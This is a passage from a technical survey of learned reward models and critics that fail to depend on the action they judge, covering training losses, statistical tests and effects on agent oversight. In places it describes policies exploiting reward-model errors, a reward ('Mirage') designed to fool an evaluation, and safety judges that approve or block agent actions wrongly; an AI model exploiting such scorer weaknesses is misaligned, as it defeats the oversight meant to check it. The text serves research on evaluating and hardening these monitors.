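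Pairwise training does little to teach a model such interactions if one kind of response usually wins. In one dataset that Mao and colleagues built, the longer response was preferred in 80% of pairs. A score based only on length can lower the loss on such data from 0.693 to 0.500. Pairwise training removes the benefit of scoring the context alone, but it can produce a score that depends on the response alone.

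### The two losses on matched data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on the same prompts and responses. People rated each of two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and indicated how much better it was. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on either the ratings or the roughly 6,800 preferences, and tested them on RewardBench.

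| Training | RewardBench | Its hardest chat category |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Pairwise | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Pairwise, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Weighted pairwise, starting from the pointwise model | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best versions of the two methods were nearly tied, and using one after the other worked slightly better. A further adjustment to the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. Ratings don't capture some of that information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

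The near tie may also reflect the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variance in HelpSteer2's human ratings. V(x) was therefore nearly constant, and pointwise training had little to gain from learning it. V(x) varies more in an agent's records of success and failure, because some tasks are much easier than others.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, also found that pointwise training can work well. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response had won or lost its comparison. When the classifier's scores were used to pick the best of 500 responses, the results were generally better than with Bradley-Terry training, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. When both responses in a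 pair answer the same prompt, each prompt has one winner and one loser, so the average target is one half for every prompt. This kind of pointwise training therefore doesn't reward learning b(x) either.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether same-context comparisons helped V₀. Trained with cross-entropy alone, V₀ ranked a problem that a policy usually solved above one that the policy usually failed in 68.6% of pairs. With comparisons alone, the figure was 57.8%, a drop they attribute to overfitting, and with both losses it was 70.5%. The comparison loss removes the context shortcut, but it helped only when added to cross-entropy, and then by only about two points. V₀ never judges an action, so this is indirect evidence about scorers that do.

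### When the data contain one action per context

No loss can recover the effect of an action if the data contain nothing to compare it with. Causal inference, the study of what would happen under different choices, has a condition for this. *Valid Data‐Driven Subgroup Selection With Uniform Guarantees in Clinical Trials* states it for patients with characteristics X, who either receive a treatment (T = 1) or do not (T = 0):

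P(T = t | X = x) > 0 for every x and both values of t.

Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one with the treatment and one without, but researchers observe only one. They can estimate the treatment's effect by comparing similar patients if the *overlap condition* holds, meaning that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

For a scorer, the condition means that every action it compares must have had some chance of occurring in that context. Suppose a household agent always took dirty plates to the sink and clean ones to the cabinet. Its records would contain no evidence about putting a dirty plate in the cabinet. Adding any function h(x,a) that is zero on the recorded pairs of context and action would change the scores but not the training loss. More records from the same policy would not help. The context also determines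 the action in these records, so a model could predict the outcomes just as well without using the action.

A model can still learn from data that record only one action in each context if the policy chooses partly at random, because similar contexts will contain different actions to compare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that preference data depend on this kind of generalisation, since people judge only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and responses. They propose *latent positivity*, a weaker condition than covering every text. If a few underlying features of the text determine the reward, the data need to cover only every combination of those features.

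Even this condition can fail. For example, work-related prompts rarely receive informal responses, and complete answers are rarely short, so a model has little evidence to separate the effects of these features.

Another requirement is that the people who judge one kind of text do not differ systematically from those who judge another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and prefer technical answers. A model trained on their preferences may wrongly learn that everyone prefers technical answers to those questions.

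The direct remedy is to record several actions from the same context, as Gao and colleagues did for their household agent and Kim and colleagues did for web pages. This is not always enough, since the critics Gao and colleagues trained on such data still ranked actions little better than chance in the most direct test.

### Responses from other prompts

Two responses to one prompt can be too similar to teach a model much. Sun and colleagues used a separate reward model to simulate a judge that makes errors. The judge chose the better response with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference in true reward. Its labels were correct 88% of the time at a gap of 2, but only 52% of the time at a gap of 0.1.

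Sun and colleagues therefore also trained reward models on comparisons between responses to different prompts. With 40,000 comparisons each, these models were better than those trained on responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when they deliberately chose same-prompt pairs of similar quality, because models trained on those pairs often failed to improve selection at all. It mostly disappeared when each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses.

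This result is surprising because b(x) no longer cancels when the prompts differ, so training also teaches the model the level of each prompt's scores. The larger gaps make the labels more reliable, which seems to have outweighed that disadvantage. The method may be harder to use with people. The judge in these experiments already scored all responses on one scale, but a person may have no clear way to compare a good recipe with a good poem.

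Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, also borrow responses but keep the prompt fixed. They split passages of web text in two, using the first part as a prompt and the second as the preferred response. The rejected responses are the second parts of the other passages in the same training batch.

This design removes the benefit of scoring the response alone. Suppose the score is g(a), and let Δ be the difference between the scores of two second parts. Each is the preferred response once and the rejected response once, so together they contribute

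−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ)

to the loss. This is smallest when Δ = 0, where the average loss is log 2. A score of the form b(x) or b(x) + g(a) can do no better. To lower the loss further, the model must learn how the response relates to the prompt.

However, a response can fit its prompt and still be bad. IntentScore, for example, barely separated correct actions from incorrect ones when trained only to match screens with their own actions. Fan and colleagues' results also depended on how difficult the borrowed responses were. When many came from the same documents as the prompts, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. When most came from unrelated passages, the gain was 0.8 points. These gains are relative to the same model before any reward training, so they do not show how the method compares with training on human preferences.

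Fan and colleagues also added a penalty on large scores, partly to keep their overall level from drifting. When the reward model picked the best of several solutions to grade-school math problems, the penalty roughly doubled the gain in accuracy. Without it, choosing among many solutions eventually worked worse than picking one at random. A drift in b(x) can't explain this, since all the candidates answer the same prompt. The researchers suggest that the penalty helped by keeping a few responses from getting wrongly high scores.

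### When each action has little effect

Even with good data, the action's effect may be too small to learn easily. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (Tallec et al., 2019) proves an extreme case of this for Q-learning, which trains a critic to predict action values and takes the action with the highest value. As the time between decisions approaches zero, the action values become equal to the state value and Q-learning breaks down.

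The reason is that the agent commits to an action only until its next decision. If that time is δt, the action can change the situation only by an amount roughly proportional to δt, so

Q(x,a) ≈ V(x) + δt · u(x,a),

where u(x,a) is the advantage per unit of time. Suppose that moving in the wrong direction for a second lowers a robot's chance of success by 0.10. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, one wrong decision lowers it by about 0.01, and at a hundred decisions a second by about 0.001. The action's term in the pointwise error is a square, so every tenfold increase in the decision rate makes that term a hundred times smaller. The context's term stays about the same size.

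Baird introduced the remedy, *Advantage Updating*, in 1994. It learns V and the advantage separately and scales each to suit the time step, so the quantity learned for the action does not shrink with δt. Tallec and colleagues prove that this method does not break down as the time step shrinks. They also tested it with deep networks in a variety of environments, whereas Baird had tested it only on one simple control problem. The dueling network also outputs the two parts separately, but it trains on their sum, so separate outputs alone do not solve the scaling problem. In mathematics, rewards for progress address a related problem by scoring the change in the chance of success instead of its level.

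The result does not apply directly to text. A short time step limits how far a robot can move, but a single word can make a solution wrong. Dividing a response into smaller steps therefore leaves a few steps with large effects and many with almost none.

Statisticians have found the same difficulty when estimating treatment effects. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) describes the *S-learner*, in which a single model predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and a variable that records whether they received the treatment. The estimated effect is the prediction with that variable set to 1 minus the prediction with it set to 0. A scorer that takes a context and an action as input compares two actions in the same way.

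Künzel and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, warn that an S-learner can ignore the treatment completely and so estimate an effect of zero. They showed this with data from a study on reducing transphobia, using a random forest of 100,000 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever variable best helps predict the outcome. The trees very rarely split on the treatment, because people's other characteristics predicted the outcome much better.

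An S-learner does not always fail this way. In a study of social pressure to vote, it gave almost the same results as Künzel and colleagues' X-learner.

One alternative is the T-learner, which fits a separate model for each treatment. Each model is trained only on people who received that treatment, so the treatment cannot drop out of the prediction. Separate models are impractical when the actions are sentences or robot movements, because there are too many possible actions. Encoding the action separately from the context, or scoring a predicted next state, makes the action less likely to drop out without requiring a model for each action.

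### Learning from the action itself

A conventional critic learns from one number for each recorded action, the return, which is the total reward that followed. Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, also train their critic to predict the action. Their method, GVC, estimates how likely an action is in a given state under each possible return, and then uses Bayes' rule to reverse the question:

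p(z | x,a) ∝ p(a | x,z) · p(z | x),

where z is the return. The action value is the average return under this distribution.

Take the household agent with the dirty plate, whose overall chance of success was 0.58. Of its successful attempts, 93% went to the sink, compared with 14% of its failed ones. For an attempt that goes to the sink, Bayes' rule gives

(0.93 × 0.58) / (0.93 × 0.58 + 0.14 × 0.42) = 0.90,

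which is the correct action value. The term p(z | x) depends only on the context, so all the information about the action comes from p(a | x,z). If the action were equally likely under every return, the result would be the state value.

Swerdlow and colleagues can only approximate the likelihood of a robot movement. They give a network the state, a return and a noisy version of the movement, and use its error in reconstructing the original. Because this approximation may be poorly scaled, they also train the resulting action value on the usual target with a squared-error loss.

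The clearest gain came on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench from it. At each decision, the robot executed the highest-scored of several candidate movements. GVC reached about 85% success within half a million steps, while the same training recipe with a conventional critic reached only about 50% after a million. The gains were small on three easier tasks.

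Swerdlow and colleagues also tested the method without the loss for predicting actions, and success on Tool Hang fell to between 45% and 50%. When they kept that loss but applied it equally to every return, so that it no longer connected actions with returns, success was about 70%. Roughly half of the benefit therefore came from predicting actions at all, and the rest from linking them to returns.

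They also trained policies on fixed sets of recorded attempts and compared GVC with a method that differed only in its critic. GVC succeeded 98% of the time on one group of tasks, versus 86% for the other method, but the two were almost tied on two other groups (65% versus 66%, and 98% versus 97%). These experiments measure task success, not how often the critic ranks the better of two movements higher, but a critic that ignored the movement could not have chosen usefully among the candidates.

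### Methods that target style and length

GVC and the comparisons within one context make a score depend more on the item it judges. Two other methods, DynaCF and PRISM, are meant to make a reward model depend less on superficial features of a response, such as style and length.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to rewrite the preferred response in each training pair, changing its formatting, wording or tone but keeping its content. They then measure how much the rewrite changes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and whether it reverses their order. The sensitivity s combines the two, and the pair's weight in Bradley-Terry training is

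w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

A pair with a sensitivity of 0.5 gets half the normal weight. The method recalculates the weights during training. Using weights fixed before training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 38.5% on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style can mislead a reward model.

With weights that Liu and colleagues updated throughout training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard part rose from below chance to 50.0%, the level expected from guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same part rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed for either model. Liu and colleagues did not test DynaCF on reward models that score individual steps or on agents.

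*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) changes the loss instead. Its method, PRISM, measures features such as a response's length, its variety of words and how much it flatters the user. One part of the loss penalises correlation between these features and the score across a training batch. Another requires a slightly larger score gap between responses when their features are similar and the model has to rely on something else to tell them apart.

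PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the best earlier method the paper lists with the same base model. On RM-Bench it scored 71.0, compared with 70.1 for the best alternative. The rewards it assigned had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, while those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model correlated strongly with length. However, it scored only 46.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which is below chance, so its choices were still unreliable when style was misleading.

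The features that Ye and colleagues measure also include helpfulness, which a good reward model should respond to, and length can matter too. The correlation penalty covers a whole batch, so it also affects differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice between two responses to the same prompt.

Neither method's correction would detect a reward model that ignores the response entirely. Rewriting the response would not change such a model's scores, so DynaCF would give every pair full weight. A model that gave every response the same score would also satisfy PRISM's correlation penalty. Both methods rely mainly on the ordinary pairwise loss to teach the model to distinguish between responses.

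## How to test whether a score depends on the action

DynaCF and PRISM would miss a reward model that ignores the response, so an evaluator has to test for that fault directly. The easiest tests to run need only the scorer, while the hardest need real outcomes or a newly trained policy. All of them work best on contexts from the scorer's intended use, each with several actions the policy might take.

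### The share of variance within contexts

One test is to score several actions in each context and subtract the context's mean score from each score. The average of the squared differences, divided by the variance of all the scores, is the share of variance that lies within contexts. A share of zero means the score does not depend on the action.

For the easy, even and hard chores in the opening example, the sums of squares are as follows.

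| | Between chores | Within chores | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chances of success | 0.640 | 0.0150 | 2.3% |
| Scores | 0.640 | 0.0006 | 0.09% |

The scorer's 0.09% shows a fault only when compared with the true share, 2.3%. Within chores, the true chances have 25 times the variance of the scores, so the scorer's gaps between actions are a fifth of the right size. If the two actions in each chore really differed by two percentage points instead of ten (0.91 and 0.89 for the easy chore, for example), a perfect scorer would also have a share of 0.09%.

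A matching share doesn't show that a scorer ranks actions correctly either, because squaring removes the sign. A scorer that reversed every true gap would also have a share of 2.3% and would always choose the worse action. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) describes a critic, trained to help choose drug doses for a tumour, whose scores changed with the dose but in the wrong direction. At states along a course of treatment that cured the tumour, the critic scored its own policy's dose above the curative one 96% of the time, by 1.26 on average.

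Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that stretching the scale at one end can also change the between-context share without changing any choice. A large share also doesn't prove that the scores reflect anything useful about the context. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, but the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating, previously between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

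An evaluator who has reference values can learn more by subtracting each context's mean from both the scores and the reference values and then correlating the two, as Landesberg did with GPT-5's grades. For the three chores the correlation is −0.33, and its negative sign shows the wrong order, which cannot be seen from the share. The slope of the scores on the true values is −0.07, where 1 would mean that the gaps between scores had the right size and sign.

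### Replacing the action

Another easy test keeps the context and replaces the action with one from a different context. The evaluator records the average change in score, divided by the scores' standard deviation. No change means that the scorer ignores the action. A large drop means that the score depends on whether the action fits the context, but it doesn't show that the scorer can judge whether the action is good.

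A large drop may also occur because shuffling creates inputs unlike any in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Shuffling one of these inputs produces pregnant men, who are absent from the training data, so the model's output for them depends on how it extrapolates. In the paper's simulation, five of ten inputs had equal effects on the outcome, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. Shuffling one input at a time made random forests and neural networks appear to rely more on the correlated pair than on the other three. The pair often seemed more important than an input with a larger true effect. With linear regression, the same test ranked the inputs correctly.

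The remedy is to swap in only actions that could plausibly occur in the context, such as other samples from the policy. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that half the average squared change in the output under such a swap equals the *total index*, the variance that remains when every input except one is fixed. For a score, the action's total index is the within-context variance, so the two tests should agree. An unrestricted swap measures something else whenever the inputs are correlated, as contexts and actions nearly always are.

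A paraphrase makes a good control. If rewording a good action lowers its score as much as replacing it with a bad one, the scorer is probably reacting to unfamiliar text.

A scorer of the form b(x) + g(a), which rates the situation and the action separately, will pass a simple swap. Scoring two actions in each of two contexts exposes it:

D = [r(x,a) − r(x,a′)] − [r(x′,a) − r(x′,a′)].

Both b and g cancel, so such a scorer has a D of zero for any contexts and actions. Suppose a good scorer gives the sink 0.90 and the cabinet 0.10 when the plate is dirty, and 0.70 and 0.95 when it is clean. Then D is 0.80 − (−0.25) = 1.05. The test needs pairs of contexts in which the better action differs, because even a good scorer can have a D of zero when the same action is better in both.

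### Swapping part of the state

An evaluator can test a state-value critic, which doesn't take an action as input, by altering the part of the state that an action would have changed. Naderi, Akherati and Chen did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) for an agent trained with PPO to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements.

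They took two observations from each of 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths of the way through, then swapped the 12 inventory entries between them and changed nothing else. An agent that carries many items has usually collected most of the available rewards, so they predicted that the critic would give a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one, in both the early and the late surroundings. This happened in 8,906 pairs, or 89%. If the critic's values moved at random, it would happen in about a quarter of pairs.

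The result shows what the critic relies on, but not whether its values were right. The rewards depend on which achievements the agent has completed. The critic cannot observe these directly, so it uses the inventory as a proxy. Giving good tools to an agent that has achieved nothing might well increase the reward it can actually expect, but Naderi and colleagues did not continue the game from the altered states to check. They did find that when stone was in view, the critic usually gave a lower value if the agent held the wooden pickaxe needed to mine it, so the inventory was a misleading proxy in that case.

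Another of their experiments compared the critic's values with and without a diamond, and with and without the iron pickaxe the agent must hold to mine it. The critic gave its highest value to the combination of diamond and pickaxe in 95.6% of 3,483 states. A critic that added a separate bonus for each would also pass this test. Computing D from the same four values would detect such a critic.

### Telling a real change from chance

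*Reward Auditor* supplies statistics for comparisons like these. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, start with M, a reward model's confidence in the preferred response (its Bradley-Terry probability), and compute it again, as M′, after changing the form of the prompt or the responses. The effect size is the average of M − M′ over all pairs, divided by the standard deviation of M − M′. To get a p-value, they flip the sign of each difference at random and repeat this B times. If c of the B repeats give a test statistic at least as large as the real one, then

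p = (c + 1)/(B + 1).

The test works because a change with no systematic effect should raise confidence as often as it lowers it. The thresholds are also adjusted for the number of changes tested, which limits false alarms.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of changes to their inputs. Five changed the prompt, such as by adding typing errors or a stray web link, and five changed the responses, such as by substituting synonyms, lengthening the text or translating it. On chat prompts, they counted 21 of the models as vulnerable. Synonyms and translation reduced performance the most.

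They then used ten of the models, five with low measured risk and five with high, to train chatbots on both clean and altered text. Chatbots trained on altered text tended to do worse when the model had higher measured risk (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from the two extremes probably made this correlation stronger than it would be for a random selection.

A reward model that ignores the response would get a perfect result on the standard audit. The audit tests changes that should not matter, and such a model's confidence is 0.5 before and after each one. To test for action-insensitivity, an evaluator can apply the same sign-flipping to r(x,better) − r(x,worse), with one pair from each context. Three contexts are far too few because they allow only eight sign patterns, so p can't fall below one in eight.

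### Saliency

An evaluator with access to the network's weights can compute gradient saliency, as Tien and colleagues did for their robot rewards. Gradients near zero for every part of the action in many contexts suggest that the scorer ignores the action. Action gradients that vary sensibly with the context are a better sign.

The gradient of a score with respect to the action gives only the slope at one point. If a scorer correctly penalizes a motor's force a with the term −a², the slope is zero at the best action, a = 0. A test run only at expert actions could therefore wrongly conclude that the scorer ignores the action. A strong gradient can also be wrong, as it was for the two arm joints in Tien and colleagues' scratching task.

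Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so evaluators often delete words or use SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues warn that SHAP also forces models to extrapolate. Saliency is more useful for finding which part of an action a scorer uses than for judging whether it uses the action well.

### Comparing with a context-only baseline

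The next test is to train a model that predicts the outcome from the context alone. If the scorer predicts held-out outcomes no better than this model, its action part adds nothing to its accuracy. The scorer in the three-chore example fails this test because it explains slightly less of the variation in success than the context average does.

A score that fails this test may still be useful for choosing an action, because pairwise training can produce scores like the pure action part in that example. The dispute over partial-input baselines showed that a strong baseline reveals a shortcut in the data but does not establish whether the scorer uses it.

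Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe a version of this test that needs no training. They use the reward model to score each prompt with the same stock reply, which thanks the user and promises to help. If these scores rise and fall with the average scores of the real responses, those averages depend on the prompt itself rather than on what the real responses have in common.

### Same-context ranking against real outcomes

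To test whether a scorer ranks the better action higher, the evaluator lets the policy continue several times after each candidate action, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did, and records how often it succeeds. The evaluator then compares actions in pairs and counts how often the scorer gives the higher score to the action with the higher success rate. Random guessing would be right for 50% of pairs. The tests that need less compute cannot establish that a scorer ranks actions correctly.

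The continuations must come from the policy whose actions the critic is supposed to value. *Zero Collapse* (2026) applies this to an agent that bids in auctions. With two decisions left, the test varies the current bid from 0 to 10 while holding the rest of the state fixed, and samples 50,000 final actions from the learned policy for each resulting next state. This produces a whole curve to compare with the critic's, with very little noise. However, the test covers only one state at one point in training, and few evaluators have the compute to run 50,000 continuations of a long task.

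With fewer continuations, noise limits the accuracy that even a perfect scorer can reach. One example is comparing two actions that succeed 55% and 45% of the time, like those in the even chore, while ignoring the cases where their success counts are equal.

| Continuations per action | Best accuracy to expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 30 | 80% |
| 100 | 93% |

An evaluator can correct for this ceiling. If the references are right in a share c of the pairs, the scorer is right in a share q, and their errors are independent, they agree in a share

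A = qc + (1 − q)(1 − c), which gives 2q − 1 = (2A − 1)/(2c − 1).

The household critic agreed with its references on 57% of pairs. If c had been 75%, as in the earlier example of commands that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, the critic would have been right about 64% of the time. The actual ceiling depends on the unknown true gaps, but repeating the continuations gives an estimate, because two independent sets of references should agree on a fraction c² + (1 − c)² of pairs, or 62.5% when c is 75%.

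The test also needs enough pairs. With 195 pairs the standard error is about 3.5 points, so 57% is only two standard errors above guessing. Pairs from the same state are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Informative pairs are also hard to collect. Gao and colleagues drew 822 states to get those 195.

Noise also distorts the reference for the variance test. In the three chores, the average squared gap between the two actions is 0.01, but estimating each action's chance from three continuations adds about 0.094 to it. Even a perfect scorer's scores would seem to vary far too little between actions when compared with that inflated reference. One solution is to run two separate sets of continuations, multiply the gap found in one by the gap found in the other, and average the products. The errors in the two sets are unrelated, so they cancel on average and leave the true squared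 gap.

### Choosing contexts where the choice matters

Randomly chosen contexts are often uninformative for this test because the choice of action may not affect the outcome. In one of the training methods that Gao and colleagues compared on ScienceWorld, every action tried led to the same final result at 82% of branching points.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the moments in a robot task when a small error can cause failure. The method trains an adversary to make a fixed policy fail by adding small disturbances to its movements, and a critic to predict failure. A state is critical if the worst small disturbance to an expert's movement greatly raises the predicted chance of failure. In a hammering task, this increase was largest while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. A slight error there could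 ruin the grasp, whereas the robot could recover from errors made farther away.

Two simpler measures missed that moment: the gap between the best action value and the average, and the variance of the action values over random actions. Both include wild movements that the policy would never make, and need a critic that is accurate for all of them.

Using the critic under test to choose the contexts makes the test circular, because a critic that ignores the action will identify no context as critical. Evaluators should therefore choose contexts using real outcomes or a separately trained model.

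Selecting contexts by their outcomes introduces bias, because many of the pairs with the largest estimated gaps have them by chance. The evaluator should use one set of continuations to choose the contexts and a fresh set to test the scorer. The evaluator should also report results for random contexts, since a scorer that works in the contexts where the action matters most may still add noise everywhere else.

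### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In simulations the evaluator may have the true reward function. Comparing it with a learned reward directly would penalise differences that don't affect behaviour, such as a different scale. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance to avoid this. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

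C(x,a,x′) = R(x,a,x′) + average of [γR(x′,A,X′) − R(x,A,X′) − γR(X,A,X′)],

where x′ is the next state, γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and the average runs over randomly drawn states X and X′ and actions A. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

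With γ = 0, which suits a single choice such as a chatbot's response, the standard form is d(x,a), the reward minus its average over actions in that context. The distance therefore depends on the within-context correlation from the variance test. For the three chores, a correlation of −0.33 gives a distance of 0.82, which is worse than an unrelated score would get.

In longer tasks, the standard form removes any *potential shaping*, a bonus of γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) for moving from state x to state x′. Such bonuses cannot change which policy is best. EPIC keeps errors in b(x) that can, so it would count the weight on joint speed that made Tien and colleagues' robot arm spin.

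Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a task in which a moving point must go around a wall to reach a goal. For each learned reward, the table gives its distance from the true reward, measured on two sets of transitions, and the true return of a policy trained on it. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, expert's transitions | Distance, expert's and random transitions | True return |
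|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, state only | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, state and action | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is a reward designed to fool the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it is higher. The expert never goes near that goal, so Mirage looks almost perfect on the expert's transitions. Adding transitions from random behaviour revealed the difference between the two rewards.

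Gleave and colleagues also prove that when the distance is small, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward can lose only a limited amount of true reward. The limit contains the factor 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99, so it is useful only for very small distances. The distance is probably more useful for comparing rewards or tracking one over time. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), for instance, reports that the distance between learned and true rewards in a small grid world began to grow after 400,000 training steps.

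### Optimising against the score

The most resource-intensive test is to use the score and see what it rewards. A smaller version uses the score to choose among a few candidates at each step, as with the household critic. Gao and colleagues repeated that test at several stages of ordinary PPO training, using each policy's own critic to compare the real next states. Choosing with the critic raised success from 68.9% to 74.6% early in training and from 89.8% to 94.0% at the end. The gain in points shrank, but the share of failures prevented grew from 19% to 41%, so an evaluator should report the gain relative to the room for improvement.

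The full test is to train a new policy on the score, then measure the learned and true rewards of both that policy and one trained on real outcomes. If the new policy's learned reward rises while its true reward stays poor, the score favours the wrong behaviour, and watching the policy will often show which behaviour that is. If the learned reward doesn't rise either, the score may be too flat to learn from, or the training may have failed.

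A policy can also perform well even though the learned reward it was trained on is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this reward goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

### Would common benchmarks reveal the fault?

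RewardBench and similar benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they would expose a reward model that ignores the response completely. They are much less likely to catch a model whose score depends only weakly on the response, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, and the paired responses often differ more than two samples from one policy would.

A reward model can also separate some pairs without judging their quality. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred solution always has its final answer in a box and the rejected one always has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. They tried 28 such changes across the benchmark. Of seven reward models of the usual scoring type, the one that originally ranked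 first lost that place after 18 of the changes.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores do not always give better results in use. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its subtler pairs also gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse chatbots after training. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models built from the same model family as the policy scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, yet the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models from other families, or trained on other kinds of prompts, could do well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but did worse in PPO.

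Comparisons within a prompt also don't measure the level b(x), which matters when selecting data across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the target ordered slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the whole pool were rated 0.12 points lower than the other model's on a scale from 0 to 4.

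These benchmarks are even less useful for an agent's individual steps, because they evaluate whole responses. WebRewardBench comes closer to the decision an agent faces, but its labels don't measure how often each action would have led to success.

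## What an action-insensitive score does when it oversees an agent

Developers use learned scores to oversee agents in four ways. They train the agent on the score, or use the score to choose among proposed actions, to approve or block a single action, or to grade a finished run. The table shows the uses that concern single actions for the easy, even and hard chores in the opening example, where the better action is always ten percentage points more likely to succeed.

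| Chore | Score of better action | Score of worse action | Normalised training signal (better, worse) | Best-of-two picks | Threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.89 | 0.91 | −1, +1 | worse action | approves both |
| Even | 0.51 | 0.49 | +1, −1 | better action | approves both |
| Hard | 0.09 | 0.11 | −1, +1 | worse action | refuses both |

### Training on the score

GRPO, a common training method for language models and agents, samples a group of responses to the same prompt. It gives the response with score rᵢ the advantage

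Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores).

Subtracting the average removes b(x), the context part of the score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of d(x,a), the action part. In the easy chore, the scores 0.89 and 0.91 are each 0.01 from their average, and their standard deviation is also 0.01, so the better action gets −1 and the worse one +1. An accurate scorer with a gap of 0.10 would produce advantages of the same size. The differences of 0.02 therefore train the agent just as strongly, and two of the three favor the worse action.

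*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two samples per group, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. The size of the difference also has no effect in larger groups that contain only two different actions. If a share p of the samples takes the higher-scored action, that action's advantage is √((1 − p)/p). A bad action that appears once in eight samples gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it outscores the alternative by 0.02 or 0.2.

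*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that the magnified differences lead the policy to exploit the scorer's errors. Without the division, the signals in the example shrink to 0.01 and training slows, but their signs are still wrong in two chores, so an agent that trained for long enough would still learn the worse action there.

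If a judge gives labels instead of finely graded scores, it may give every attempt in a group the same label. The agent then learns nothing from that group, even if one attempt was much worse than the others. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which uses a language model to judge the safety of tool-using agents during training, avoids this by having the judge compare attempts in pairs. Four attempts take six comparisons. The judge may declare a tie. Otherwise, it would have to guess when it could not tell two attempts apart, and the agent would be rewarded based on that guess.

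No published experiment appears to have trained agents on safety judges that differed in same-context accuracy and then counted the agents' harmful actions. The closest evidence is the robot trained on Robometer's scores, which barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one. Training made the robot open both drawers more often.

### Choosing among candidates

Best-of-two picks the better action in one chore out of three, so the agent does slightly worse than it would by tossing a coin. The accurate b(x) doesn't help because both candidates share it.

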